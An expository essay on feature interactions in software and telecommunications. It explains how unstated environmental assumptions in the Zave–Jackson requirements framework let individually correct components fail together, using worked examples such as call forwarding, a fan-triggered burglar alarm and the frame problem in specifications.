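# Unstated environmental assumptions as a cause of failures between components

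## What is a feature interaction, and where does a specification keep its assumptions?

Engineers build large software systems from components, which separate teams specify, program and test independently. Even if each component does what its specification requires, the system may misbehave when the components run together. Telephone companies encountered this problem early. From the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let them add optional services, which they called features, to the ordinary call. A feature interaction is a change in one feature's behaviour caused by the presence of another. The term now covers components of any kind, including those in cars and smart homes, and most writers use it only for unwanted changes.

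Pamela Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), which she wrote at AT&T, describes a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A system built from features can be described as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the base (here the plain telephone call), each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them. Much of the difficulty comes from this operation, because reading F1 and F2 separately doesn't show what it will do to them. Telephony has more trouble than most fields because all its features modify the same basic service.

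The standard example of a feature interaction, which *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) also uses, pairs call waiting with call forwarding. Suppose Dana is on the telephone when a second call comes in. Under call waiting, the switch plays her a beep and lets her put the first caller on hold. Under call forwarding on a busy line, the switch sends the second call to a number she chose earlier. Each feature works on a line without the other, but on a line with both, they both apply to the second call, and neither feature's description specifies which should handle it.

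Some interactions are wanted, a point Zave complains is missing from most of the literature. Her example is a set of "busy treatments", features that forward a call, interrupt the person called, retry later or offer voice mail. Each has an action, a condition that enables it and a priority, and the switch carries out only the enabled treatment with the highest priority. A low-priority treatment therefore sometimes does nothing even though its own description calls for action. This interaction is intentional, because it lets engineers add a treatment without changing the older ones. Without the priority rule, adding a treatment with condition "E2" would require them to rewrite an older treatment's condition from "E1" to "E1 and not E2".

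Whether an interaction is good can also depend on facts that no switch records. For example, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, her calls should go to Carol's telephone, because Bob can be reached there. If Bob is on holiday and Alice has borrowed his office, her calls should stop at Bob's telephone, because forwarding them again would send them to Carol, Bob's secretary. The switch settings are the same in both cases, but the people are in different places and are forwarding their calls for different reasons.

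### The machine and its environment

Zave and her colleague Michael Jackson developed a vocabulary for such facts. Zave recalls on her website that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic matters, including control and the meaning of requirements. They set out their ideas mainly in the 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave says its lesson is that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

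The University of Waterloo's course sheet *Terminology* takes its definitions from that paper. The environment is the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine is the computer-based system that the developers will build and connect to the environment. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) points out that these terms are relative. For the people who write an operating system's kernel, the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment. So for the author of call waiting, call forwarding is also part of the environment.

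A machine and its environment can affect each other only through shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. In Jackson's example of a lift, switching on the motor is a shared event that the machine controls. A floor sensor coming on is also a shared event, but the environment controls it. A passenger who tires of waiting and walks away is a private event of the environment, one that the machine cannot detect. Customers mostly care about private events, such as people arriving at the right floor, so the machine has to influence these events indirectly, through causal chains that already exist in the world.

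Statements about the environment can be in the indicative mood, describing what is true whatever the machine does, or in the optative mood, describing what the customer wants the machine to make true. Jackson warns that an indicative statement must describe the environment as it will be with the machine in operation, because new machines change habits. For example, police officers who receive many false calls from an automatic alarm may start to treat its calls differently, and a description of how they behaved before the alarm was installed would then be wrong.

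Such an alarm makes a convenient example of the whole framework. Let it telephone the police when a sensor registers movement. Three descriptions are needed:

- the requirement, R: if an intruder enters the house while the alarm is on, the police learn of it within 60 seconds;
- the specification, S: whenever the alarm is on and the movement signal appears, the machine dials the police within 5 seconds and plays a recorded message when the call connects;
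- the domain assumptions, W: an intruder triggers the movement signal within 10 seconds of entering; a call that the machine dials connects to the police within 30 seconds; the officer who answers understands the message within 15 seconds.

The delays add up to 60 seconds, so S and W together entail R. Logicians write this as W, S ⊢ R. (Jackson writes E for W, and other authors write K or D.) If a burglar cuts the telephone line before climbing in, the police learn nothing, even though the code has no fault and the machine still dials within 5 seconds of the signal, as S requires.

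Jackson's lift example has the same structure, with real dimensions. The floor sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. If the program switches the motor off at that moment, the car rises another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. The 8 inches are a property of the lift and appear nowhere in the program. If the car in another building coasted for 12 inches, the same program would stop it almost 4 inches above the floor.

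Jackson insists that W and S must entail R, meaning that R follows from them with no further knowledge of the environment. An implication is not enough, because "if W and S hold, then R holds" could itself be a claim about the world, which might be true for reasons that nobody wrote down.

### What the specification leaves to other documents

The specification S may mention only shared phenomena. Jackson also requires that developers can show, from logic and the properties of a general-purpose computer alone, that S is achievable. Programmers can therefore discuss whether their software is adequate without knowing the customer's requirement or the facts about the environment.

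A drawback of the Zave–Jackson scheme is that it keeps a specification's assumptions in W, a separate description often written by different people, so somebody who receives only S receives none of them. An engineer who buys the alarm's software on the strength of its specification can find out from that document when the software dials, but not that the alarm depends on a working telephone line.

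"Four dark corners" therefore asks for more than a specification before it counts requirements work as finished. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, reproduces its five conditions, which come to this:

1. There is a set of requirements. The customer accepts each one, and an informal check has confirmed that together they express everything the customer wants from the project.
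2. There is a set of statements of domain knowledge, and an informal check has confirmed each of them as true of the environment.
3. There is a set of specifications. They do not constrain the environment, they mention no unshared actions or states, and they do not refer to the future.
4. A proof shows that the requirements follow from the domain knowledge and the specifications.
5. A proof shows that the specifications and the domain knowledge are consistent with each other.

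Jureta shows that the consistency proof is needed because, in classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Without the proof, a specification that contradicts itself or the facts would count as satisfying every possible requirement.

If the conditions are applied strictly, an assumption is unlikely to go missing, because a proof that needs a fact not in W will fail and somebody will notice. But engineers seldom write out a full proof, and readers of an informal argument fill its gaps with common sense. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) show this with a traffic light in their lecture slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*. The specification rules out green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The requirement follows only if drivers obey the lights and their cars work, but many people would accept that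 it follows without noticing those assumptions. The lecturers call the completed argument "hand-wavy".

The other route is possible even when the proof is perfect, because W may contain a general statement that is true most of the time but omits an exception. For example, a proof can use the statement "A call that the machine dials connects to the police", which omits the condition "unless something else is using the line". Jackson regards this as a permanent difficulty, since any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. The informal check in condition 2 has to catch them, and it can catch only those that the person carrying it out thinks of.

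Condition 3 bans a specification from constraining the environment, which prevents another way of hiding assumptions. Suppose somebody adds to the alarm's specification that the movement signal never appears while the family is asleep. The signal is a shared phenomenon, but the environment controls it, so no program can guarantee this. If the statement is true, it belongs in W, where people can check it.

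Less obvious violations are possible. Suppose S requires a call to the police after every movement signal and also forbids two calls within ten minutes. These rules are consistent with each other and with W, because the signals might come far apart. If two come close together, however, the machine cannot obey both rules. The specification has in effect assumed that signals will be well spaced, without saying so. Zave and Jackson, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, later condensed their framework into "A reference model for requirements and specifications" (2000), which deals with this case. For every behaviour of the environment that W allows, the machine must have a response that keeps to its specification and is compatible with W. This is a stronger test than finding one possible history in which everything fits.

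### Kinds of assumption

The contents of W are a mixture, and it helps to sort them by subject.

Some assumptions concern the physical world. In the Waterloo slides, a turnstile collects a fee from everyone who enters a park, which works only if the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow under. A more serious case is the accident of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw airport on a rainy day. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* says the accident might have resulted from an implicit belief that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. An aircraft can move on a film of water without its wheels turning.

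Others concern users, such as the drivers at the traffic light or the householder who has to remember to switch the alarm on. Assumptions about the platform, meaning the hardware and services that the software runs on, include that the power stays on and the circuits work. Godfrey and colleagues ignore power failures at their traffic light because they are rare where the lecturers live. Where failures are common, they note, the specification might call for a back-up battery to flash the lights red in all directions. The same specification can therefore be complete in one country but not in another. To avoid assuming that drivers obey the light, they also propose steel walls that rise from the road on red, but these walls need electricity. An engineer can often replace one assumption with another that is easier to defend, but can hardly get rid of them all.

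The remaining kind of assumption concerns other components, and it matters most for feature interactions. The alarm works properly only if the telephone line is free when it dials and no other device causes movement in front of the sensor, as a fan would if a ventilation program switched it on. Van Lamsweerde gives an example from a car. A controller should release the handbrake when the driver wants to start, but it cannot detect what the driver wants, so it monitors the engine speed. The designer reasons that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator, which raises the engine speed and so releases the brake. The designer also assumes the reverse, that a rise in engine speed means the driver wants to start. But when the air conditioning comes on during a hot day, it also raises the engine speed, and the controller releases the handbrake even though the driver does not want to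 start.

Both devices in the car work correctly, but the assumption that only the accelerator raises the engine speed is false, because a component that seems unrelated to the brakes also raises it. Van Lamsweerde concludes that feature interactions may force engineers to examine more of the world than the subject of their project suggests. The framework has a weakness here, because it defines the environment as the *relevant* part of the world, and someone has to judge what is relevant before doing the analysis that might show that judgement to be wrong.

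Van Lamsweerde also sorts assumptions by what an engineer can do about them. An expectation prescribes how a person or device outside the machine should behave, for instance that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce it, but a written procedure or training may help. A domain hypothesis, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°", prescribes nothing and may turn out false. A domain property rests on a law of nature and should hold everywhere. The Warsaw landing shows that people can mistake a hypothesis for a property.

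### Three ways for an assumption to be missing

In ordinary speech "the specification left it out" covers at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

Perhaps the assumption went unstated because the alarm's designers never imagined that a fan could start by itself in an empty house. They would then have needed a method for discovering such assumptions, since more careful documentation would not have helped.

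In other cases, somebody knew the assumption but did not write it down. An installer with twenty years' experience routinely keeps movement sensors away from fans and would find it odd to put this on paper. A good interview, or a form with the right question, could bring out this knowledge.

The assumption may also be written down, but where the person who combines the parts will not look. The warning about fans is on page 30 of the sensor's installation manual, while the engineer who connects the ventilation program to the house network reads only the interface descriptions. The separation of S from W makes it easy to leave the warning out of the interface description in good faith, since that description is supposed to contain only shared phenomena.

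The three can be hard to tell apart after an accident, because in each case the description that the integrating engineer used leaves out the assumption. In what follows, an omitted assumption is a condition that a component needs in order to meet its requirement but that its description does not state, whatever the reason.

Some software engineers support the idea that such omissions explain feature interactions. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* considers interactions that should have been obvious from the specifications, and attributes most of them to wrong assumptions about the environment and other components. Zave is more cautious, and lists assumptions about technology as one of eight common causes. The stronger claim, the omitted-assumption view, is that unwanted feature interactions arise because the descriptions of components leave out conditions that the components depend on,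 whether these concern the physical world, users, the platform or other components. The combination fails when it runs in circumstances, often created by another component, in which such a condition is false.

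## How can components that each work alone fail together?

By the rules of ordinary logic, two components that each come with a valid proof ought to work together as well. Suppose one component has the specification S1, the domain assumptions W1 and the requirement R1, and another has S2, W2 and R2. Their developers have proved each requirement separately:

- S1, W1 ⊢ R1
- S2, W2 ⊢ R2

Classical logic, which mathematicians use for everyday proofs, is monotonic: a conclusion, once proved, survives the addition of further premises. A proof is a list of steps, each of which relies on certain premises or on earlier steps, and a premise that no step uses cannot spoil it. The proof of R1 from S1 and W1 is therefore also a proof of R1 from S1, W1, S2 and W2. The same holds for R2, and writing one proof after the other gives:

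- S1, W1, S2, W2 ⊢ R1 and R2

Call waiting and call forwarding fail together, as do the handbrake controller and the air conditioning, even though the argument should cover these pairs too, since it doesn't depend on what the components do.

Researchers who define feature interactions through proofs face this puzzle. Thomas (1997), in *Modelling and Analysing User Views of Telecommunications Services*, gives the usual formal test. If a telephone network has one property with one feature and a second property with another feature, it should have both properties when it has both features. If it doesn't, the features interact. Classen (2007), in *Problem-Oriented Feature Interaction Detection in Software Product Lines*, built a similar test on the Zave–Jackson entailment, but admitted in a footnote that no system could meet his definition of an interaction in classical logic.

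A fuller version of that definition appeared a year later. Classen, Heymans and Schobbens (2008), in *What's in a Feature*, had noticed that published definitions of "feature" mix requirements, specifications and design in different proportions. They proposed to treat a feature as a triple (R, W, S), with its own requirements, domain assumptions and specification. A set of two or more features interacts if it meets three conditions:

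1. Each feature satisfies its own requirements in isolation.
2. Together, the features do not satisfy all their requirements.
3. If any one feature is removed, the remaining ones do satisfy theirs.

The third condition keeps the sets small. Without it, an interacting pair plus any unrelated feature would count as a "new" interaction of three. According to the monotonicity argument, the first two conditions can never both be true.

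Since such failures do happen, the argument must break down somewhere when it is applied to a running system. The combined premises may contradict each other, in which case the proof is valid but worthless. A premise may be false where the machine runs. One of the original proofs may have relied on an unwritten default, an assumption people make until they hear otherwise. Or the operation that combines the components may do something other than join their specifications with "and".

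### Premises that contradict each other

*Compatibility Issues between Services supporting Networked Appliances*, by Kolberg, Magill and Wilson, describes a smart home whose owners are away. A security service switches lamps on to make the house look occupied, while a power-saving service switches unnecessary lamps off. If one service's specification requires a lamp to be on at nine in the evening and the other's requires it to be off, the specifications contradict each other. An engineer who checked only whether the requirements follow from the specifications would find nothing wrong, because everything follows from contradictory premises.

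Classen and colleagues therefore ask for six proofs. They apply them to every feature and also to every product, meaning every selection of features that the company could sell:

- S does not contradict itself;
- W does not contradict itself;
- R does not contradict itself;
- S and W do not contradict each other;
- W and R do not contradict each other;
- S and W entail R.

In classical logic, two of these would be enough. If S and W are consistent with each other and together entail R, then all three can be true at once, and the other four results follow. The extra proofs still help an engineer locate a fault. For example, if W and R contradict each other, the customer has asked for something the environment makes impossible, and rewriting the program won't help.

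Most specifications don't contradict each other as directly as the two rules about the lamp, because their rules have conditions. In *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements*, Bredereke (2004) recalls a Bell Canada calling card that let its holder charge calls from any telephone to a home account. Pressing "#" ended the current call and allowed another without a new authorisation code. His voice mail at work, however, required callers to press "#" after the mailbox number and again after the passcode. Anyone who used the card to check the voice mail had to press "#" to continue, but "#" was also the calling card's command to end the call.

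The calling card's rule is "if the caller presses #, the call ends", and the voice mail's rule is "if the caller presses #, the call continues". The rules are consistent because both are true as long as nobody presses the button. Together they entail that nobody who reaches the voice mail with a calling card ever presses "#". A consistency check would pass, because there is a possible history in which no caller gets as far as entering a passcode. Bell solved the problem by changing the card's rule so that the call ended only if the caller held the button down for at least two seconds.

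### The alarm and the ceiling fan

A similar conclusion, true on paper and absurd in practice, comes out of the standard smart-home example. Kolberg and colleagues described a climate service that starts a ventilation fan and so sets off the movement sensor of the burglar alarm. Classen took the example from them. Five statements about one room are enough to work it through, if timing is ignored:

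- B: there is a burglar in the room.
- M: the sensor registers movement.
- P: the system calls the police.
- H: the room is hot.
- F: the ceiling fan is running.

In the formulas below, an arrow (→) means "if … then", and a double arrow (↔) means "if and only if". The alarm comes with three descriptions:

- S1: P ↔ M. The system calls the police if and only if the sensor registers movement.
- W1: B → M. A burglar causes movement.
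- R1: P ↔ B. The system calls the police if and only if there is a burglar.

Half of R1 follows directly, because a burglar causes movement and movement causes a call. The other half, that the police come only when there is a burglar, also requires the assumption that only burglars cause movement (M → B). Nobody wrote this assumption down, and in an empty house it seems too obvious to mention.

The fan's specification, S2, is that the fan runs when the room is hot (H → F). Its requirement, R2, is the same statement, so R2 follows immediately from S2. A running fan also sets off the sensor (F → M), but nobody wrote down this physical effect.

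Suppose we write down both missing lines. If the room is hot, the fan runs; if the fan runs, the sensor registers movement; if the sensor registers movement, there is a burglar. The premises therefore entail H → B, meaning that a hot room contains a burglar. This is absurd, but the premises don't contradict each other, because they are all true of a cool, empty room with the fan off, and also of a hot room that happens to contain a burglar. The six proofs all succeed, and R1 and R2 both follow, as the monotonicity argument showed they would.

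The fault appears only if the model also includes the possibility of a hot room with no burglar. An engineer can describe one such case by adding the premises "H" and "not B", and then derive the contradiction in four steps. The test in the reference model of 2000 is more systematic. It requires the machine to have an acceptable response to every behaviour of the environment that W allows. On its own, W allows a hot room with no burglar and no movement, provided the fan is off. But S2 requires the fan to run, and then W cannot be true. No response satisfies both S and W, so the combination fails the test. The calling card also fails this test, because nothing in W stops a caller from pressing "#".

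The outcome changes if one or both of the unwritten lines stay out:

| Lines written down | The alarm's own proof | Both components together | After adding a hot room without a burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| M → B and F → M | Succeeds | R1 and R2 follow, and so does "a hot room contains a burglar" | Contradiction |
| Only M → B | Succeeds | R1 and R2 follow | No contradiction; the model predicts no call |
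| Only F → M | Fails | R1 does not follow | No contradiction; the model predicts a false call |
| Neither | Fails | R1 does not follow | No contradiction; the model leaves open whether there is a call |

If M → B is missing, the alarm does not provably meet its requirement in isolation. A strict engineer therefore notices the gap before anybody buys a fan, and this would not count as an interaction by the definition above.

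The problem is worse if only F → M is missing. Then both separate proofs succeed, the joint proof succeeds, and even assuming a hot, burglar-free room leads to no contradiction, because the fan in the model doesn't trigger the sensor. In the real house, the police still arrive. More deduction from the same premises would not reveal the error, because none of them connects the fan with the sensor.

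It isn't obvious who should have written that line. A fan manufacturer has no reason to know about movement sensors, and the effect exists only where somebody installs both in one room. The alarm's manufacturer would hardly find it easier to list the exceptions. Kolberg and colleagues mention that blinds and windows moved by the climate service have the same effect. The security service's own option of moving the curtains to make the house look occupied may have it too.

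The example also shows that the same accident, with the fan and the sensor behaving identically, can involve different breakdowns of the argument depending on what the documents contain. If the alarm's designer wrote M → B, the hot room illustrates a false premise, and if somebody also added F → M, it illustrates a contradiction under certain conditions.

Writing the assumptions down reveals that R1 and R2 conflict in a house with this equipment, but it does not resolve the conflict. If the engineer changes S1 so that the system ignores the sensor while the fan is running, the false calls stop, but the system misses any burglar who comes during that time. No other rule based on this sensor would do better, because while the fan runs, the sensor gives the same signal whether or not a burglar is there. The owner has to buy a different sensor, move the fan, or accept a weaker requirement, such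 as one that keeps the fan off while the alarm is on.

### Conclusions that a new premise can overturn

An alarm designer who believes that the alarm works has probably never considered the sentence "only burglars cause movement". It is more natural to read W1 as a complete list of causes. Burglars are the only cause of movement that anyone has mentioned, so movement means a burglar. This is default reasoning, which isn't monotonic. When the fan's description adds a second cause, F → M, movement means a burglar or a running fan, and the conclusion P ↔ B no longer follows.

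On this reading, the alarm and the fan meet all three conditions for an interaction. Classen and colleagues allow such reasoning by replacing ⊢ with |∼, which stands for an entailment that need not be monotonic. They don't prescribe a form for the proof, which could consist of tests or even the argument "Dijkstra programmed it" (referring to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra), if developers can justify relying on it.

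For automatic checking they needed a formal language, and they chose the Event Calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced for describing events and their effects. It has events, which happen at points in time, and fluents, which are properties that can change, such as whether a light is on. One formula says that an event happens, another that an event starts or ends a fluent, and a third that a fluent holds at a given time. Its axioms include a law of inertia: a fluent that holds goes on holding until some event ends it. To apply the law, an engineer has to know that no such event has occurred, and the usual convention is to treat the events on record as the only ones. (The law is an answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.)

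*Using the Event Calculus to Reason about Problem Diagrams* (Classen, Laney and colleagues, 2008) expresses the three descriptions in the event calculus for a pair of traffic lights at the ends of a single lane used in both directions. Under W, a red pulse turns a unit's stop light on and its go light off, and a green pulse does the opposite. R lists the lights that must be on at certain seconds of a two-minute cycle. For instance, the first unit must show "go" at second 0 and "stop" at second 50. S lists the pulses, each one second before the change it must cause.

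The formal requirement, R, specifies only five light states per cycle and relies on inertia to keep the lights unchanged in between. Suppose another team adds a component for ambulances that turns the first unit green at second 55. The second unit turns green at second 60, as R requires, and cars enter the lane from both ends. The lights were meant to prevent this, yet every state that R lists still occurs on time. R expresses that purpose only if no other component sends pulses.

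Classen, Laney and colleagues point out that Event Calculus descriptions generally don't distinguish a system's inputs from its outputs, so engineers can't use them to verify that the system copes with every possible input. That kind of test exposed the problem with the fan. Without it, an engineer has to think of the hot room with no burglar and add it to the model.

Classen implemented the approach in a prototype called FIFramework. It collects the formulas for a chosen set of features and passes them to Decreasoner, an Event Calculus program by Erik Mueller, which translates them into a problem for a standard logic solver. Classen tried it on a smart-home product line with 16 features, specifying one product with 11 of them in 30 formulas. The tool revealed two interactions. One was between an "away from home" feature and an energy-control feature, which have the same names as the features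 in the conflict over lamps that Kolberg and colleagues describe. The other was between the police-call feature and the heating feature, whose ceiling fan caused false alarms.

This is evidence that a program can find an interaction when the descriptions contain the facts that connect the components. It is much weaker evidence that the method finds facts nobody thought of, because the fan problem had already been published, and no solver could have derived a false alarm from formulas that did not link the fan to the sensor. Classen and colleagues say that their example and tool "are not realistic" and serve only to show that the approach is feasible.

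They also say that the tool must handle larger systems before they can try a real case. The simplified smart home in their paper has five optional components, which allow 31 products, and each further independent option roughly doubles the number. When a product fails, someone still has to work out which features are responsible, because the prototype does not automate that step. The work required also grows exponentially with the number of features.

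A new component can also remove an interaction. In another example from Classen and colleagues, two features each print a log on the same dot-matrix printer. Each works alone, but if both run, the first to reach the printer shuts the other out. A third feature adds a software layer that accepts print jobs from several programs at once, and with all three installed, both logs appear. The smart home of Kolberg and colleagues has a similar conflict over a video recorder, which the security service needs for its camera while the entertainment service may be recording a programme.

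Default reasoning handles both steps. With one logging feature, the engineer assumes that the printer is available. Adding a second feature makes this assumption unsafe, and adding the software layer makes it safe again. If W had stated without exception that the printer never serves more than one program, adding the layer would only have contradicted W, because in monotonic logic a new premise cannot cancel an earlier one. The rule needed an exception, "unless something shares the printer out", which its authors could not have specified in detail before the layer existed.

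The definition of an interaction also fits the printer case poorly. Classen and colleagues say that a system contains an interaction whenever some subset of its features interacts. By that rule, the three-feature system contains an interaction because its two logging features interact as a pair, even though the whole system works. An engineer who tested features two at a time would therefore have rejected a working product. Their procedure avoids this false report because it checks the whole product first and looks for the features responsible only if that check fails.

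### Combinations that are not conjunctions

The monotonicity argument combines S1 and S2 with "and", so both remain in force, but engineers often combine features in other ways. Thomas complains that formal work on telephony usually leaves the combining operation undefined, and she questions the point of using a formal notation in that case. Zave holds that an inconsistency is always a bad interaction, but that defining inconsistency precisely requires knowing the combining operation and the language of the descriptions.

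Her prioritised busy treatments show how the operation can invalidate a proof. Suppose voice mail has the condition E1, and call forwarding has the condition E2 and a higher priority. If a call can receive only one treatment, joining "if E1, offer voice mail" and "if E2, forward the call" with "and" produces a contradiction whenever E1 and E2 are both true. The priority rule prevents this by weakening the first rule to "if E1 and not E2, offer voice mail". Any proof that needed the original rule in full is then no longer valid. Suppose the telephone company had promised, when voice mail was the only treatment, that every caller who finds the line busy can leave a message. That promise fails when a customer adds forwarding, even though the voice mail description has not changed. A third treatment with a still higher priority would weaken the rule again, changing its condition to "E1 and not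 E2 and not E3". The author of voice mail therefore cannot tell from its description alone when it will be offered.

The phrase "unless a treatment with higher priority is enabled" fits the definition of an omitted assumption, because the promise holds only when no such treatment is enabled. Zave, however, sees leaving the phrase out as the whole benefit of the arrangement. The omission does harm only if somebody relies on the voice mail description as though it were complete.

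A fixed priority is sometimes too crude, so Thomas lets the order depend on the state of the call. While Dana is talking to one person, call waiting takes precedence over forwarding on a busy line, and the next caller makes her telephone beep. Once she has two calls in progress, forwarding takes precedence and the switch forwards the third. This makes it sensible to sell her both features, which conflicted over the second call in the simple version of the example.

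Thomas combines features with "or" instead of "and". In each state, any action that at least one feature allows is a candidate, and the precedences decide among the candidates. An interaction then shows up as an unexpected choice, where two features allow different actions and no precedence decides between them. She also warns against treating every lost property as a fault. Some features are meant to override others. For example, the network prevents a caller from ending a call to the emergency services. Call waiting, too, necessarily changes what it means for a line to be busy.

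Bredereke goes further and calls features "inherently non-monotonous". Call forwarding prevents calls to the original destination and creates calls to a new one, so it both removes and adds behaviour in the basic telephone service. Adding it is therefore not a refinement, which would add detail to a description while keeping everything it already guaranteed. In the Intelligent Network, an architecture telephone companies adopted for adding features to their switches, a feature can interrupt the basic call at a defined point, run its own steps, and let the call resume at almost any other point. If the proof that a basic call works depends on a step in between, it does not cover a call in which a feature skips that step, so the engineer who adds the feature has to prove the property again for the combined system.

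## Why do specifications leave out things they depend on?

A complete specification would have to list everything an action leaves unchanged, everything that could prevent it and everything it causes indirectly. Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers learned how hard each of these lists is to write when they tried to describe everyday actions in logic so that a program could plan with them. They called these difficulties the frame problem, the qualification problem and the ramification problem, respectively. People who specify a telephone feature or a burglar alarm face the same difficulties, usually without noticing, because human readers fill the gaps.

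### What the description of one action omits

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation. They used the situation calculus, a notation in which an action turns one state of the world, called a situation, into the next. Their premises covered the obvious points. The caller has a telephone and a telephone book, and the other person is listed and at home. After looking up a listed number, the caller knows it, and dialling the number of somebody at home starts a conversation.

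The proof failed because nothing in the premises ruled out that the caller lost the telephone, or that the other person went out, while the caller was looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes repaired it by adding to the rule about looking up numbers that the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still in afterwards, but they called such additions "quite ad hoc". An author would need a similar addition for every action and every fact that the action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. With n actions and m changeable facts, that could mean as many as m × n additions.

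The rule about dialling has a different defect. It is sometimes false. McCarthy and Hayes list seven ways for the plan to go wrong, including a page torn out of the book, an inked-over number and a fault in the telephone system. An author can add a condition to exclude each of these, but can always think of another way for it to fail. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy later called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with a rowing boat. Crossing a river in the boat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and so on without end. The burglar alarm's assumption that a call to the police connects within 30 seconds has the same weakness.

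The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. In one example, a circuit has a battery, two switches and a lamp that is on if and only if both switches are closed. Switch 2 is closed and switch 1 is open, so the lamp is off. Somebody then closes switch 1. Mentioning the lamp in the description of this action would be tedious, so the writer describes only the switch and relies on the general rule to determine the lamp's state. But if everything the description doesn't mention stays as it was, the lamp stays off, which contradicts the rule.

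Assuming that things stay as they were unless a rule forces them to change doesn't fully solve the problem. Either of two further changes would satisfy the rule about the lamp: the lamp could light, or switch 2 could spring open. To exclude the second outcome, the specification must also state that the switches control the lamp and not the reverse, which "if and only if" doesn't express. Sorting the facts into independent ones (the switches) and dependent ones (the lamp) works in this circuit, but it fails when one fact is both, as with a switch that people can flip by hand but that a relay can also open.

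A single accident can involve all three problems, as when the ceiling fan set off the alarm. The alarm's designer took movement to mean a burglar and left out the qualification "unless something else is moving." The fan's designer left out an indirect effect. Whoever installed the fan assumed a frame condition, that starting the fan would not change the sensor's signal.

The frame problem is easier to contain than the qualification and ramification problems. Once an engineer has fixed the sets of actions and variables, the list of what each action leaves unchanged is long but finite. The list of conditions that must hold for an action to work has no such limit, and the list of its indirect effects depends on what else is in the environment.

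### "And nothing else"

Software engineers commonly specify a procedure, a piece of program that other programs can call, by two conditions. The precondition must hold when the procedure starts, and the postcondition must hold when it ends. A telephone company might specify a procedure called SetForward like this:

- precondition: the customer pays for call forwarding on this line;
- postcondition: this line's forwarding number is the number that the customer entered.

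A program that sets the number and also deletes the customer's voice mail greeting satisfies both conditions. So does a program that gives every other line in the city the same forwarding number. No reasonable programmer would write either, because everybody who reads the postcondition assumes that nothing else changes.

In *"And nothing else changes"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993) identified the inability to say that nothing else changes as the source of much trouble in formal specification, and connected it with the frame problem, which was then over twenty years old. Suppose a system has 10 procedures and 20 variables, and each procedure changes 2 of the variables. For each procedure, the author has to state that the other 18 variables keep their values, which makes 180 statements. Very few people would read them, and a mistake would be hard to see. If someone later adds a variable,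 all 10 procedures have to be checked to decide whether each leaves it unchanged.

A literal "nothing else changes" added to each procedure is short but often too strong. The problem arises in object-oriented specifications, which define new kinds of object by extending old ones. For example, a company might define a business line as a kind of telephone line, so that it inherits SetForward, but also require SetForward to record the change in a log. The business line then violates the original specification if that specification forbids all other changes, but a specification that permits all other changes also permits deleting the greeting. The author means that nothing else changes unless another part of the specification provides for it, and the ordinary notation cannot express that.

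Borgida (1992), in *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications*, sorted the proposed remedies into two families. One abbreviates the frame conditions. For instance, each procedure might list the variables it may modify, and by convention it leaves all others unchanged. The other builds the frame conditions into the meaning of the specification language, for example through the principle that things don't change unless they have to.

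That principle can allow more than one result, as with the two outcomes in the circuit. Suppose a postcondition requires two departments' budgets to add up to 10 million, and they now stand at 3 million and 5 million. Raising either budget by 2 million is a smallest possible change, so the principle doesn't determine which department gets the money.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter instead adapted a proposal from artificial intelligence called explanation closure. The author goes through the variables and states, for each, which procedures could explain a change in it. For the forwarding number, the axiom might be:

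- if a line's forwarding number after a procedure differs from the number before it, the procedure was SetForward or CancelForward.

This also means that no other procedure changes the forwarding number, provided that procedures with different names really are different. One axiom therefore replaces a separate frame statement for each of the other procedures. In the system with 10 procedures and 20 variables, each procedure changes two variables, which makes 20 changes. On average, then, one procedure changes a given variable and nine don't, so 20 closure axioms replace 20 × 9 = 180 frame statements.

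| | Separate frame statements | Closure axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Original system: 10 procedures, 20 variables | 180 | 20 |
| One more variable, which one procedure changes | 9 new statements | 1 new axiom |
| One more procedure, which changes 2 variables | 18 new statements | 2 old axioms to rewrite |

The axioms use only standard predicate logic, so engineers can work with existing theorem provers. Borgida and colleagues outline an algorithm that generates them from the preconditions and postconditions, as long as the author keeps to a restricted language. They also claim that the axioms remind authors of things they forgot. Someone who reads that only SetForward and CancelForward change the forwarding number may remember that the company's operators can reset it too.

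This reminder works only if a person reads the axioms and knows about the operators. If an algorithm generates the axioms from the specifications alone, and the specification of the operators' reset procedure mistakenly omits the forwarding number, the resulting axiom rules out any effect on that number. The specification previously left the matter open and now contains a false statement, which is still easier to find by testing or review than a gap.

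### When a new component changes an old variable

The last row of the table matters most for feature interactions. A new procedure only adds to the existing frame statements, but with closure axioms the engineer has to retract an earlier statement, and monotonic logic has no operation for that.

Suppose another team adds a feature that lets customers take calls wherever they are working. When Dana logs in at a colleague's desk, the switch changes her line's forwarding number to the colleague's number. The team's specification describes this effect correctly. But under the old closure axiom, only SetForward and CancelForward can change a forwarding number. Together, the specification and the axiom imply that Dana can log in only at a desk where her calls already go, since logging in anywhere else would change the number. As with the hot room that had to contain a burglar, the combined description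 is consistent, but its conclusion is absurd.

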